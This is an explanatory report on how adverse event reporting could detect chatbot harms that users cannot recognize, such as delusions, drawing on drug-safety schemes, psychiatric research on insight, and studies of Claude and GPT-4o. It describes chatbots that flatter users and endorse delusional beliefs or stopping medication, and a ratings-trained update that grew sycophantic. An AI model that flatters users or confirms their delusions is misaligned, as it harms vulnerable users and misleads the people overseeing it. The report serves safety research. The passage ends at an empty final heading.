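# Adverse event reporting for AI systems when affected users lack insight

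## What is an adverse event report, and what does it mean to lack insight?

An adverse event report is an account of harm that someone suffered during or after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. Drug regulators have collected these reports for decades, because the trials held before a drug goes on sale are too small and too short to reveal every harm. The reports are part of pharmacovigilance, which is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines after they reach the market. Some researchers now want something similar for artificial intelligence. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) includes adverse event reporting among the safety duties that should continue throughout a chatbot's life.

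The drug model of adverse event reporting depends on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong. A patient who develops a rash usually notices it. But suppose a man comes to believe, over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, that he has discovered a new law of physics. He does not feel harmed, and may feel better than he has in years, so he sees nothing to report. His relatives may not know that anyone would want a report from them. Whether surveillance could still find his case depends on what a report has to contain and on exactly what he fails to recognize.

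### How a report travels

Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs, is a typical reporting system. Someone notices an event, such as jaundice a week after starting a new tablet, suspects the tablet and fills in a form. According to MHRA's *Suspect an adverse reaction?*, a suspicion is enough, and patients, caregivers and health professionals can all report. Staff enter the report into a database, and MHRA doctors, pharmacists and scientists assess it alongside trial data, the medical literature and information from regulators abroad. Analysts also repeatedly search the accumulated reports for unrecognised harms. Forty reports of jaundice in people taking the same tablet may start an investigation, even though a single report rarely shows that the tablet was the cause.

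Reporting works much the same way in the United States. *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, a guide from the US government research centre NCATS, explains that families and caregivers can write to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to the manufacturer, which must pass the report on as regulations specify. Pharmacovigilance specialists call these unsolicited accounts spontaneous reports.

The minimum content of a valid drug report is surprisingly thin. EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) put into effect in March 2026, follows an international standard and requires four elements:

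- an identifiable patient;
- an identifiable reporter;
- at least one suspect product;
- at least one adverse event or suspected reaction (or certain other observations, such as an overdose).

The "identifiable" requirement is easy to meet. An age group, a sex or a set of initials is enough for the patient, and the reporter may stay anonymous as long as they are a real person. None of the four elements requires the patient to have noticed anything. The EMA counts friends, relatives and caregivers among possible reporters, and it treats a medically trained coroner as a health professional. But it expects the reporter to have first-hand knowledge. If a neighbour passes on what she heard from a cousin, the report is incomplete, and the company receiving it should try to verify that the patient and an original witness exist.

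So the rules allow third-party reports, meaning reports from anyone other than the affected person. In practice, reporting still relies on the patient. MHRA's *What happens after you report?* advises people who hear of a loved one's side effect to encourage that person to report it. This is sensible advice for a side effect like jaundice, but it would do little for the man with the new law of physics, because his sister would first have to persuade him that there was a side effect.

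Regulators also distinguish events from reactions. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence in a person exposed to a product, whatever its cause. It becomes a suspected adverse reaction when a causal link is "at least a reasonable possibility", in the EMA's wording. The EMA treats a spontaneous report as a suspected reaction even when the sender gives no opinion on the cause, because it takes reporting to imply suspicion. Databases of suspected reactions are therefore expected to include many events that the product did not cause. The FDA cautions users of its own database that a report does not establish causation, since the underlying disease or another drug may have produced the event. The same caution applies to chatbots. Someone who becomes psychotic during a month of heavy use might have become psychotic anyway, and the heavy use might itself have been an early symptom.

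A signal falls between suspicion and proof. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) defines it as information that suggests a new, potentially causal association between a product and an event, or a new aspect of a known one, and that is likely enough to be real "to justify verificatory action". A known side effect that starts to appear in younger patients, or lasts longer than doctors thought, can also be a signal. European regulators then check that the supporting documents are sound, decide whether the signal needs discussion at European level, rank it by urgency and assess all the available evidence. Even a "confirmed" signal means only that the association needs further investigation, not that anyone has shown the product to be the cause.

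### What insight is

In psychiatry, insight is roughly what the man with the new law of physics lacks. The psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis offered a provisional definition in 1934, "a correct attitude to morbid change in oneself", and warned that "correct", "attitude", "morbid" and "change" each needed discussion. David (1990), in *Insight and psychosis*, argued that insight is a matter of degree and has distinct, overlapping components:

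- awareness of illness, which includes recognising that the illness is mental;
- relabelling of symptoms, the ability to recognise a voice as a hallucination, or a conviction as a delusion (a false belief that survives strong evidence against it);
- acceptance of help, which David called compliance with treatment.

Rose and Harvey (2024), in *Anosognosia in schizophrenia*, still use much the same components for what they call clinical insight.

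A person can have one component of insight without the others. David describes a 27-year-old man who believed that electricity was building up inside his brain. He asked for psychiatric treatment, reasoning that psychiatrists know about the brain and use shock therapy, but had no idea that his illness was mental. People can also recognise signs of illness in others that they miss in themselves. David cites interviews by Wing and colleagues (1964) with 113 men with schizophrenia who were about to leave hospital. Only 23% took their own delusions and hallucinations as a sign of illness, while 46% would have regarded another person who reported hearing voices as mentally ill. Similarly, a chatbot user might recognise somebody else's delusions in a news story, miss their own, and continue the conversation.

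Insight can also return. When Cutting (1985), whom David also cites, questioned 20 people whose schizophrenia was in remission, 17 said that they had been ill. Affected people can therefore file a report after they recover. But insight alone is not enough, because, as David points out, a person can have it without knowing what caused the illness. A woman may accept after her recovery that she was deluded, but not file a report because she never suspected the chatbot.

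Anosognosia, from the Greek for "without knowledge of disease", means being unaware of one's own deficit. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word in 1914 for patients who did not know that one side of their body was paralysed. David retells a later case in which an examiner placed a patient's paralysed left hand between his own two and asked whose hands these were. The patient calmly answered that all three belonged to the examiner. Doctors now use the word far more widely. Pia, Amador and colleagues (2026), in *Anosognosia in neurological and psychiatric disorders*, apply it to stroke, Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and anorexia nervosa, among others, and doubt that any one mechanism explains them all. Babinski left open whether his patients lacked the knowledge or were protecting themselves from it. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative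 Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, traces this question back to those first observations. The answer has some bearing on reporting, because gentle, persistent questioning might draw out a fact that someone is avoiding, but a better form will not help a person report something they do not know.

The concept of insight has critics within medicine. *Dangerous Liaisons?*, a study of how experts talk about insight in the Court of Protection (which decides matters for people in England and Wales who lack mental capacity), reports their objections that researchers define the term differently from study to study and that the concept favours the view of scientific psychiatry over that of the patient's culture. The essay *Insight into “Insight”* adds that the usual definitions rest on notions such as "pathology" and "need for treatment", which are not plain matters of fact. The paralysed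 patient who says his hand is his examiner's is still mistaken, but a relative or doctor who writes that someone "lacks insight" may be recording a disagreement.

For product harms, it helps to define insight more broadly, as awareness that one is ill or being harmed, that a belief may be false, and that help is needed. This definition also covers people who have no illness.

### Why some harms go unseen

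Who else might notice a harm depends largely on why the affected person misses it. In psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that occurs in schizophrenia and several other conditions, the false belief is itself the symptom. "They think it's reality," the psychosis researcher James MacCabe told Hart (2025), in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*. People with mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, may miss the harm because they feel splendid. Several of the studies that David reviews found poor insight and elevated mood together. In both conditions, people nearby may notice the change well before the person does.

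Dementia impairs the abilities people need to notice their own decline, such as comparing this month with last month and remembering the result. *Cognitive anosognosia and behavioral changes in probable Alzheimer's disease patients* reviews evidence that unawareness is common even in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, though it varies considerably from person to person. Someone with an intellectual disability may feel acute distress but be unable to connect it to an app, or to find and complete a form. Carers are the likely reporters for both groups, if they know about the app.

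Children can fail to recognise a harm even when they are not ill. A ten-year-old who has talked to a companion chatbot for as long as she has owned a phone has no earlier state to compare with her current one, and she is unlikely to know that reporting schemes exist. Her parents and teachers may notice that she has become withdrawn but not know what the chatbot writes to her at night.

Gradual change in adults who are otherwise well is harder to identify. There is no clear moment when a person becomes dependent on a chatbot or starts to trust it above friends, and the person values the product that may be causing the harm. The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* groups emotional dependence, overreliance on a chatbot's judgement and social withdrawal with psychosis-like episodes. In a survey by the American Psychological Association (APA), 36% of psychologists said that patients were developing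 a level of dependency on a chatbot, and 15% said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. In drug regulation, the EMA gives the development of dependency as an example of an event that may count as serious even when nobody goes to hospital. Friends find gradual harm harder to recognise, because a changed opinion or a new habit is often not a sign of harm.

A user who dies cannot report the event, and a report that records only the death is a poor one. The EMA asks companies not to submit cases that contain only an outcome, such as death, unless local rules require it. Families, doctors and coroners have to reconstruct what came before.

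The evidence on insight is richest for psychosis and mania. Psychiatrists have studied insight in psychosis for generations and know in some detail how it fails. Researchers know much less about whether healthy adults can tell when months of conversation have shifted their beliefs.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Chatbot-associated delusions are delusions that arise, worsen or take their content during heavy chatbot use. The press calls them "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis and which few specialists like. MacCabe told Hart that "psychosis" may be a misnomer, because the cases mainly involve delusions and not the hallucinations and disordered thinking that the word usually includes. *Digital Adverse Events* objects that "AI-induced psychosis" is too narrow and implies a degree of causality that the evidence does not support. Olisaeloka and colleagues keep "AI psychosis" as a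 provisional label. They propose that a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user can entrench a delusion, but they find it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability drives people to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. The psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news stories, but it never reached his clinic. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he distinguishes chatbots that trigger a first illness from those that amplify an existing one, help to write a developing delusional story, or become the subject of the delusion, and he considers the first very rare. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center did notice a rise in patients with AI-related delusions and so searched their hospital's records, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), but they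 too found such cases rare overall. Whether chatbots cause delusions remains an open question. Published case histories include people with no previous psychotic illness, but these cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

### One case from four sides

In an invented example, Martin, a 34-year-old surveyor, asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet and drifts into talking about prime numbers. Six weeks later he is awake most nights, convinced that he and the chatbot have found a pattern that will open every bank vault in the world. He believes the chatbot is a collaborator who understands their discovery. His sister notices that he has lost weight, cancels dinners and reads to her from his phone. She finally takes him to a doctor, who observes twenty minutes of rapid speech and a fixed belief, and reads in his notes that he has an uncle with bipolar disorder. Unless somebody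 mentions the chatbot, the doctor may well record a first manic episode and not suspect that any product was involved. Staff at the provider, the company that runs the chatbot and holds its conversation logs, could read thousands of messages and every reply that encouraged him. But the logs would not mention the lost weight or the uncle unless Martin had typed them in, and the staff may know him only as an account name.

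The sister could send a report that contains all four elements if she knows which chatbot it was. The doctor could too, after asking one more question. Under drug rules, the provider might not have a valid report even with a log of Martin's entire decline, because the EMA tells drug companies that a username alone does not confirm that a real patient exists. If the sister and the doctor both report, an analyst has to work out that the two reports describe the same man. The EMA lists reports of the same event by a consumer and a health professional among the common causes of duplicates, which make signals harder to detect.

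## Why do users' own reports and ratings miss these harms?

Martin, the surveyor in the invented example, would not have sent anyone a complaint during the six weeks he spent on the prime numbers. If the app had asked him to rate a reply, he would probably have pressed the thumbs-up. Report forms and rating buttons both collect a user's opinion of what is happening, and a delusion distorts that opinion. For most faults the opinion is good evidence, because the user can discover the mistake. Someone whose chatbot gives the wrong train time, for example, finds out at the station.

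Every reporting scheme misses some of the harms that occur, a problem called under-reporting. Under-reporting distorts the evidence more when it is differential, meaning that it is greater for some groups or products than for others. If users report nearly all the wrong train times but almost none of the delusions, delusions will look rarer than they are, however many complaints the provider receives.

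### How often insight fails

Clinicians usually measure insight by interview. With the Scale to Assess Unawareness of Mental Disorder, they rate how aware a patient is of having a mental disorder, of what medication does and of the illness's social consequences, and then ask about individual symptoms. In 1994 the psychologist Xavier Amador and colleagues reported that, among about 400 American patients, nearly 60% of those with schizophrenia were moderately to severely unaware of being ill. An earlier World Health Organization study used a different interview, the Present State Examination, and found that 97% of people with acute schizophrenia lacked insight, which made lack of insight more common than hearing voices. The two figures probably differ both because of how ill the patients were and because the interviews use different thresholds for lack of insight.

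Clinicians often rate insight in mania with one item of the Young Mania Rating Scale. A patient who admits to being ill and agrees to treatment scores 0, and one who denies any change in behaviour scores 4. Good estimates of how many people lack insight are scarcer for mania. The Treatment Advocacy Center, an American campaign group, estimates that about 40% of people with bipolar disorder lack insight, but that figure includes people who are depressed or between episodes, and insight is usually worse during mania.

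Dementia researchers often assess patients' insight by comparing their account of their impairment with a carer's. In the Anosognosia Questionnaire for Dementia, both answer the same 30 questions about the patient's memory, everyday tasks and behaviour. Patients count as unaware if the carer reports much more impairment than they do, so the method assumes that the carer is right. Estimates of the share of Alzheimer's patients who are unaware range from roughly 20% to 80%, depending on the stage of the disease and the cut-off.

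These figures do not apply directly to chatbot users. They come from people whom a clinic or hospital had already identified, and someone who has held a strange belief for two weeks may doubt it more than a patient who has held one for ten years. People who lack insight also sometimes complain. A man who believes his neighbours are watching him through an app may well complain to its maker, but he will report spying rather than a delusion.

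### What ratings reveal

The most direct evidence on ratings comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for replies that could give users false beliefs, replace users' value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead users to act against their own values. They call the first "reality distortion potential", and it is the closest of the three to a delusion.

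Language models read the private conversations so that staff did not have to. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also graded four conditions that might make harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot or an acute personal crisis. Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, the model looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had drafted. Finally, the system grouped similar conversations and summarised each group for the researchers.

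More than 95% of the grades fell within one level of human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because "moderate" counts as agreement with "severe". The screening step missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. At that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily, though one user could account for several. "Severe" covers fabricated information as well as replies that confirm a delusional belief, so not all of the users were deluded. In the most common pattern, a user shared a suspicion or a grand idea, Claude endorsed it emphatically, and the user built on the endorsement.

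Signs that users had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most expressed continued belief and no regret. Sharma and colleagues think the figure is probably a minimum, because they examined each conversation in isolation, and a user who later regrets acting on a reply may never return to tell the chatbot.

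The team studied ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average for all three kinds of distortion. Where there were signs of actual harm, approval fell well below average if users had acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that were not theirs, but it stayed above average if they had adopted false beliefs.

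The definitions explain part of this contrast. Harmful actions were often identified by the user's regret, and a user who has just written "it wasn't me" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which only a satisfied user would make. Users who have adopted a false belief do tend to leave positive ratings, but this doesn't show that people enjoy false beliefs more than bad advice.

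The ratings have other weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic says that people who rate conversations may not resemble its other users, and that their ratings probably over-represent very good and very bad experiences. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more sceptical reply. The study also mainly measures potential rather than confirmed harm. The researchers interviewed no users and had no diagnoses, and the data cover only Claude.

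Even so, the result matters for any company that looks for harm in user complaints. Suppose, with invented figures, that users give a thumbs-up to 80% of all rated conversations and 88% of those with distortion potential. They then give a thumbs-down to 20% of all rated conversations but only 12% of those with distortion potential. Conversations with distortion potential would be three-fifths as common among the thumbs-down as in the whole rated set, so reviewers would find more of them by sampling rated conversations at random.

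### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can also help cause the problem. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training pushes a model to raise (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

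Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with that of other users. Those who tried it liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation for The New York Times, reports that they were also more likely to come back every day. The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that the new version felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that might have settled the disagreement. It relied on the users' approval and completed the launch on 25 April, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

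Users began complaining almost immediately. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, a BBC report by Gerken, describes a user who claimed that ChatGPT had praised them for diverting a runaway trolley towards several animals to save a toaster. Another wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. The company admitted in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

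The withdrawal is weak evidence that self-reporting catches these harms, because the people who complained could mostly see what was wrong. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of the posts were informal tests, in which users fed ChatGPT absurd or alarming prompts to see how it would respond. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes one such "example prompt" from a commentary account on X, about giving up medication and leaving one's family. The person who asked about the trolley and the toaster was not facing a real choice either. Someone who believed the praise had much less reason to post a screenshot.

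Dai and colleagues argue that people on social media caught this fault because it affected nearly everyone and made for funny or shocking posts, and that they could easily miss a failure that affects only a few users. OpenAI's response supports this argument. Public complaints led the company to withdraw the version, but the late-March version it restored as the default also flattered users, though less conspicuously. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them.

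In March, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, Altman and other OpenAI executives received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate, and the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that the emails had put the new behaviour "on our radar". Anyone sorting the emails by tone would have classed them as praise. To recognise them as possible adverse event reports, a reader had to focus on what the writers described and ignore how pleased they were. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, which it later did to estimate how many of its users were in crisis.

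### Four stages before a report

A user who does recognise a harm still has to decide to report it. The research firm Woodnewton studied that decision for the MHRA, which runs the Yellow Card scheme. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, spoke to 200 people in Britain: 131 adults who used or might use mental health apps, 39 teenagers, and 30 professionals such as doctors, nurses and social workers. Of the adults, 93 had a diagnosed mental health condition. The researchers assumed that anyone who reports an adverse event must pass through four stages:

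- understanding that the technology could cause one;
- recognising that a particular person might be experiencing one, or might have done so;
- knowing that there is a way to report it;
- feeling confident and motivated enough to do so.

Many people dropped out at the start. Most participants thought mental health apps had little risk or impact, although AI worried them more. One GP said, "Until today, it never entered my head that an app could cause problems."

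Participants expected users to find it very hard to recognize harm. They thought that people struggle to track their own mood "from the inside", that mental health goes up and down for many reasons, and that some self-deception is likely. If an app failed to help, they tended to conclude that it did not suit them. Some feared that an AI might learn a user's negative thoughts and repeat them in a stronger form, and that the user would be unlikely to notice or seek help. Participants had much more confidence in health professionals' ability to identify harm than in users' ability to do so.

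Few participants had heard of the Yellow Card scheme. In a separate 2024 survey, 14% of the public said they knew a little or a lot about it. Nobody in the study, including the doctors, thought of it unprompted as the place to report harm from an app. But this lack of awareness may matter less than these results suggest, because participants were generally confident they could find the right organisation if they wanted to complain.

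Participants in one study mostly did not want to report harms. When told about a fitness app whose bad advice had caused a serious back injury, many said they would stop using the app and assume the injury was their own fault. People can notice a back injury without psychiatric insight, so even obvious harms may go unreported. Sending a Yellow Card report also brings the sender no treatment or compensation, and Humphreys and colleagues compare it to giving blood. Participants added that complaining would be especially hard for someone already struggling with their mental health.

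The study is a limited guide to chatbot-associated delusions because it concerns mental health apps, most of which are not general chatbots, and records what people expected to do rather than what they did. It also contains little direct evidence about relatives, since only six of the adults cared for an adult who used such an app. But its four stages help show how losses accumulate. Every percentage in the table below is invented and applies only to people who have passed the stages above it.

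| Stage | User | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Understands that a chatbot could cause harm | 40% | 40% |
| Recognises the harm in this case | 5% | 50% |
| Knows of a way to report it | 15% | 15% |
| Is confident and motivated enough to report | 20% | 40% |
| Reports per 10,000 harmed users | 6 | 120 |

For the user, 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.20 is 0.0006, or 6 reports for every 10,000 people harmed. The same calculation for the relative gives 0.012, or 120 reports. Most of this twentyfold difference arises because the relative is ten times as likely to recognize the harm. The relative's greater willingness to report only doubles the total.

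The totals depend entirely on the invented figures, but with any figures, the share of harms reported cannot exceed the smallest percentage in the chain. Only 5% of harmed users would recognise the harm, so 95% would send no report even if every user understood the risk, knew about the scheme and was eager to report. A campaign that raised knowledge of the scheme from 15% to 60% would quadruple both totals, adding 18 reports from users and 360 from relatives, so publicity produces more reports when it reaches relatives. The recognition figure for relatives is the most doubtful in the table, because it requires someone to notice the change and connect it to a chatbot. For a user who lives alone and sees nobody, it may be close to zero.

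The participants' favourite remedy would not help much with delusions. Many of them wanted apps to ask users now and then how things were going, perhaps with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A very low score could lead to a question about harm, then a link to the Yellow Card scheme. This might work well for someone made anxious by an app's reminders. But the Claude ratings suggest that a user like Martin would press thumbs-up and never see the question about harm. Some participants also wanted apps to watch for worrying patterns of use and ask for feedback when they found one. That could flag Martin's nights without sleep even though he was happy with the chatbot, but if the flag only led to another question for him, his answer would be no more reliable than before.

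### When insight returns

People with psychosis often regain insight, as most of those in Cutting's small study had, and some then report what happened to them. The Human Line Project, a support group, collects accounts from people who have come through a chatbot-related crisis and from their families. In the invented table, if recovery raised the user's chance of recognising the harm from 5% to 50%, the total would rise from 6 reports to 60.

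A recovered user can also provide information that nobody else can. Martin's sister saw that he had stopped eating properly, but only Martin knows which reply persuaded him that the pattern was real, or that he began to doubt it one morning until the chatbot convinced him again. If he has kept the conversation, he can provide its exact words and dates, which might help show whether the chatbot caused the episode. If his messages show that he had gone three nights without sleep before he first mentioned bank vaults, this would suggest that a manic episode was already under way and that the chatbot at most made it worse. If weeks of increasingly grand conversation came before the first bad night, the chatbot would seem a more likely cause, though neither order would prove the cause in a single case.

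Delay makes a report less useful, however. Someone who became deluded during the April 2025 update and recovered that autumn would have been reporting on a version that OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. The report could still help investigators understand what went wrong, but it could not have protected anyone else from that version. The evidence may also be gone. A user who deleted the app may have only their memories to report, and Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited period, which is why Sharma and colleagues had to rely on rated conversations to study changes over time.

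Reports made after recovery rely on memories that the illness and recovery may have distorted. A person who has since read about "AI psychosis" may overstate the chatbot's role, while someone who feels ashamed may leave out the messages in which they pressed it to agree. Late reports also come only from people who recovered, suspected the chatbot and were willing to revisit the episode, so they miss people who died or still hold their delusions. These reports can't be used to estimate how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many people recovered without reporting it.

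Analysts can correct at least one of these problems if the form asks for three dates: when the trouble began, when the person recognised it and when they sent the report. Analysts who had only the last date would count a delusion that began in April but was reported in autumn as an autumn case, and might attribute it to whichever model the company was running by then.

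## How have drug-safety systems found harms that patients did not notice?

Drug regulators have dealt with late and missing reports for more than sixty years, but they have still found some harms that patients did not notice or did not link to a drug, such as compulsive gambling in people who took tablets for Parkinson's disease. Relatives and doctors supplied many of the reports, but reports alone rarely established that a drug had caused the harm.

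### How the American system works

The FDA keeps reports about medicines in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In March 2026 it began to merge FAERS with its databases for vaccines, medical devices and other products into one platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The agency had been handling about 6 million reports a year across seven databases. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, as the old databases did. Most researchers still use the name FAERS.

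Reports sent directly to the FDA go through its MedWatch programme, which has one form for professionals and another for the public. The public form has separate questions about the person who had the problem and the person filling it in, so a wife can report on her husband in her own name. Direct reports are voluntary, but manufacturers, which supply the great majority of FAERS reports, have a legal duty to report. According to Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, a company sends an expedited report when an event had a serious outcome and the drug's label does not already describe it. The deadline is 15 days, and other events go into later, non-expedited reports.

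These rules are better suited to capturing harms like liver failure than harms like gambling. The FDA counts an event as serious if it leads to death, a hospital stay, disability or something of similar medical importance. A man who has lost his savings in a casino may have suffered none of these, so a company might class his case as non-serious. FDA slides from when FAERS held about 24 million reports list companies' non-serious reports among the database's contents only for newer products, so his case might never have entered it if the drug was an old one.

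Staff at the company or the agency code each account with terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a standard vocabulary that lets a computer count similar events together. A wife might write that her husband has remortgaged the house to play slot machines, which the coder can record as "pathological gambling". But if she writes only that he has become a different person, the coder may choose "personality change", and an analyst who later searches for gambling will not find his case.

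*Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* (Lakhan, 2026) counted 32.8 million FAERS reports on the day the new platform opened, about 2.1 million of them received in 2025. Health professionals accounted for 48.8% and consumers for 48%. FDA's *FAERS Reporting by Healthcare Providers and Consumers by Year* (2015) defines a consumer as anyone the report does not document as a healthcare provider, so the category includes patients, spouses, parents and neighbours. The published shares therefore don't show how many reports come from relatives. Reports involving a death give a rough idea of how much the system already relies on people other than the patient. There are nearly 2.9 million of them, or about one in eleven, and few of those patients can have sent the report themselves.

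The share of reports that come from professionals rather than consumers is uncertain. Lakhan believes that the new dashboard counts manufacturers' submissions as professional reports, which would inflate the professional share. But the FDA's 2015 description classifies a report by the person who first told the manufacturer, so a wife who phones the company is still a consumer. Other information is often missing. For example, 38.5% of the reports don't give the patient's age.

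### How the Yellow Card scheme works

The Yellow Card scheme is smaller, and its records distinguish more kinds of reporter. It has collected more than 1.3 million reports since 1963, according to the MHRA, which assessed over 101,000 adverse drug reaction reports in 2024–25. Doctors can report through some patient-record software, and patients have been able to report since 2005. Reporting is voluntary for both, but drug companies are legally required to report serious reactions.

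In *The Yellow Card scheme*, the MHRA asks for reports of all serious suspected reactions to established drugs, even well-known reactions, but not every minor one. For new drugs under additional monitoring, which carry an inverted black triangle on their leaflets, it asks for every suspected reaction, however slight. Regulators know least about a drug in its first years on sale, so even a report that looks trivial can be useful.

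The rules on reporting for someone else are awkward for a relative like Martin's sister. MHRA's *How to report to the Yellow Card scheme* allows people to report for another person "with their permission". Guidance from AWTTC, the Welsh centre that promotes the scheme, is slightly broader. Its *Yellow Card reporting for patients, carers and the public* says that people can report for their child, for someone they are responsible for, such as a spouse or an adult child, or for someone who asks them to. Martin's sister is not responsible for him, and he is unlikely to give permission for a report about a harm he does not believe in. Neither page mentions patients who lack insight.

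A carer who does report can select "carer" on the form, and a parent can select "parent". MHRA's *Freedom of Information request on Yellow Card reports by profession (FOI 21/868)* (2022) gives the totals from January 2019 to June 2021, leaving out Covid-19 vaccines:

| Who reported | Reports | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPs, hospital doctors and other physicians | 32,758 | 26.3% |
| Consumers and other non-professionals | 19,581 | 15.7% |
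| Patients | 18,895 | 15.2% |
| Parents | 2,552 | 2.0% |
| Carers | 963 | 0.8% |
| Coroners | 34 | 0.03% |
| Pharmacists, nurses and everyone else | 49,795 | 40.0% |

Parents and carers sent 2.8% of the reports. The share from all relatives and friends is probably higher, because a brother or a neighbour might choose "consumer" as their reporter type. If every consumer were reporting for somebody else, the share would rise to 18.5%. The MHRA also warns that people do not always fill in this field accurately. Still, the figures suggest that relatives send a small part of the scheme's reports and coroners send almost none. MHRA's *FOI 23/121* (2024), which gives yearly counts from 2010 to early 2023, shows that coroners never sent more than 45 direct reports in a year.

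The same counts show how much people report when asked. Members of the public sent 9,921 direct reports in 2020 and 362,506 in 2021. The MHRA attributes the jump to the Covid-19 vaccination programme, in which every recipient got a leaflet explaining how to report. Tens of millions of people had also just received a new product, so the leaflet can't explain the whole increase. Some of the habit of reporting may have lasted. The public sent 27.6% of direct reports in 2019 and about 44% (13,968 of 31,976) in the year to September 2022, excluding reports about Covid-19 vaccines.

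### How much goes unreported

The usual estimate is that reporting schemes miss about 94% of adverse drug reactions. This is the median from 37 studies in 12 countries, reviewed in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006). In each study, researchers searched intensively for reactions, then checked how many of those they found had also reached a reporting scheme. In the middle half of the studies, the share missed ranged from 82% to 98%.

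Serious reactions are reported somewhat more often, though not in every setting. In five studies of general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for serious reactions. Nineteen studies that each followed one serious reaction to one drug had a median of 85%. MHRA's *Yellow Card*, an appeal to health professionals, gives a similar estimate, that only 10% of serious reactions are reported.

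Reporting rates vary so widely between reactions that no single correction factor can turn a count of reports into a count of harms. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared Yellow Cards with English hospital records for 20 kinds of reaction between 1996 and 2000. For some kinds, the MHRA had received no Yellow Cards at all. For others, it had received 130% as many as the hospitals had recorded, which means that the hospitals had missed cases too.

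Hazell and Shakir's 94% also excludes harms that neither the patient nor the researchers connected with the drug, because it is the share of *detected* reactions that nobody reported. Suppose a research team finds 100 reactions in a hospital, six of which led to Yellow Cards. The team would calculate 94% under-reporting. If another 100 patients had started gambling because of a drug and nobody had made the connection, the real figure would be 97%, but the team would still publish 94%.

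### What patients' reports add

*Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) compared 5,180 reports from patients with 20,949 from health professionals, all sent to Britain's scheme between October 2005 and September 2007. The proportion of serious reports was similar in the two groups, although some doctors had feared that opening the scheme to patients would fill it with trivial complaints. Patients described their reactions in more detail, listed more of them per report and more often explained how the reactions had affected their lives.

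The team then searched for potential signals twice, once in the professionals' reports alone and once in all the reports together. The combined set produced more signals overall, although a few disappeared, which can happen because extra reports change the background against which analysts judge a drug. Patients' reports also contributed 47 serious reactions not yet listed in the drugs' official product information.

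This is good evidence for letting the public report harms, but weaker evidence about harms that patients lack insight into, since most of these patients had noticed a problem and blamed a medicine. Relatives' reports may be most useful for details about everyday life. For example, a wife can report that her husband has sold the car, which a doctor might record only as "behavioural change".

### Gambling on Parkinson's drugs

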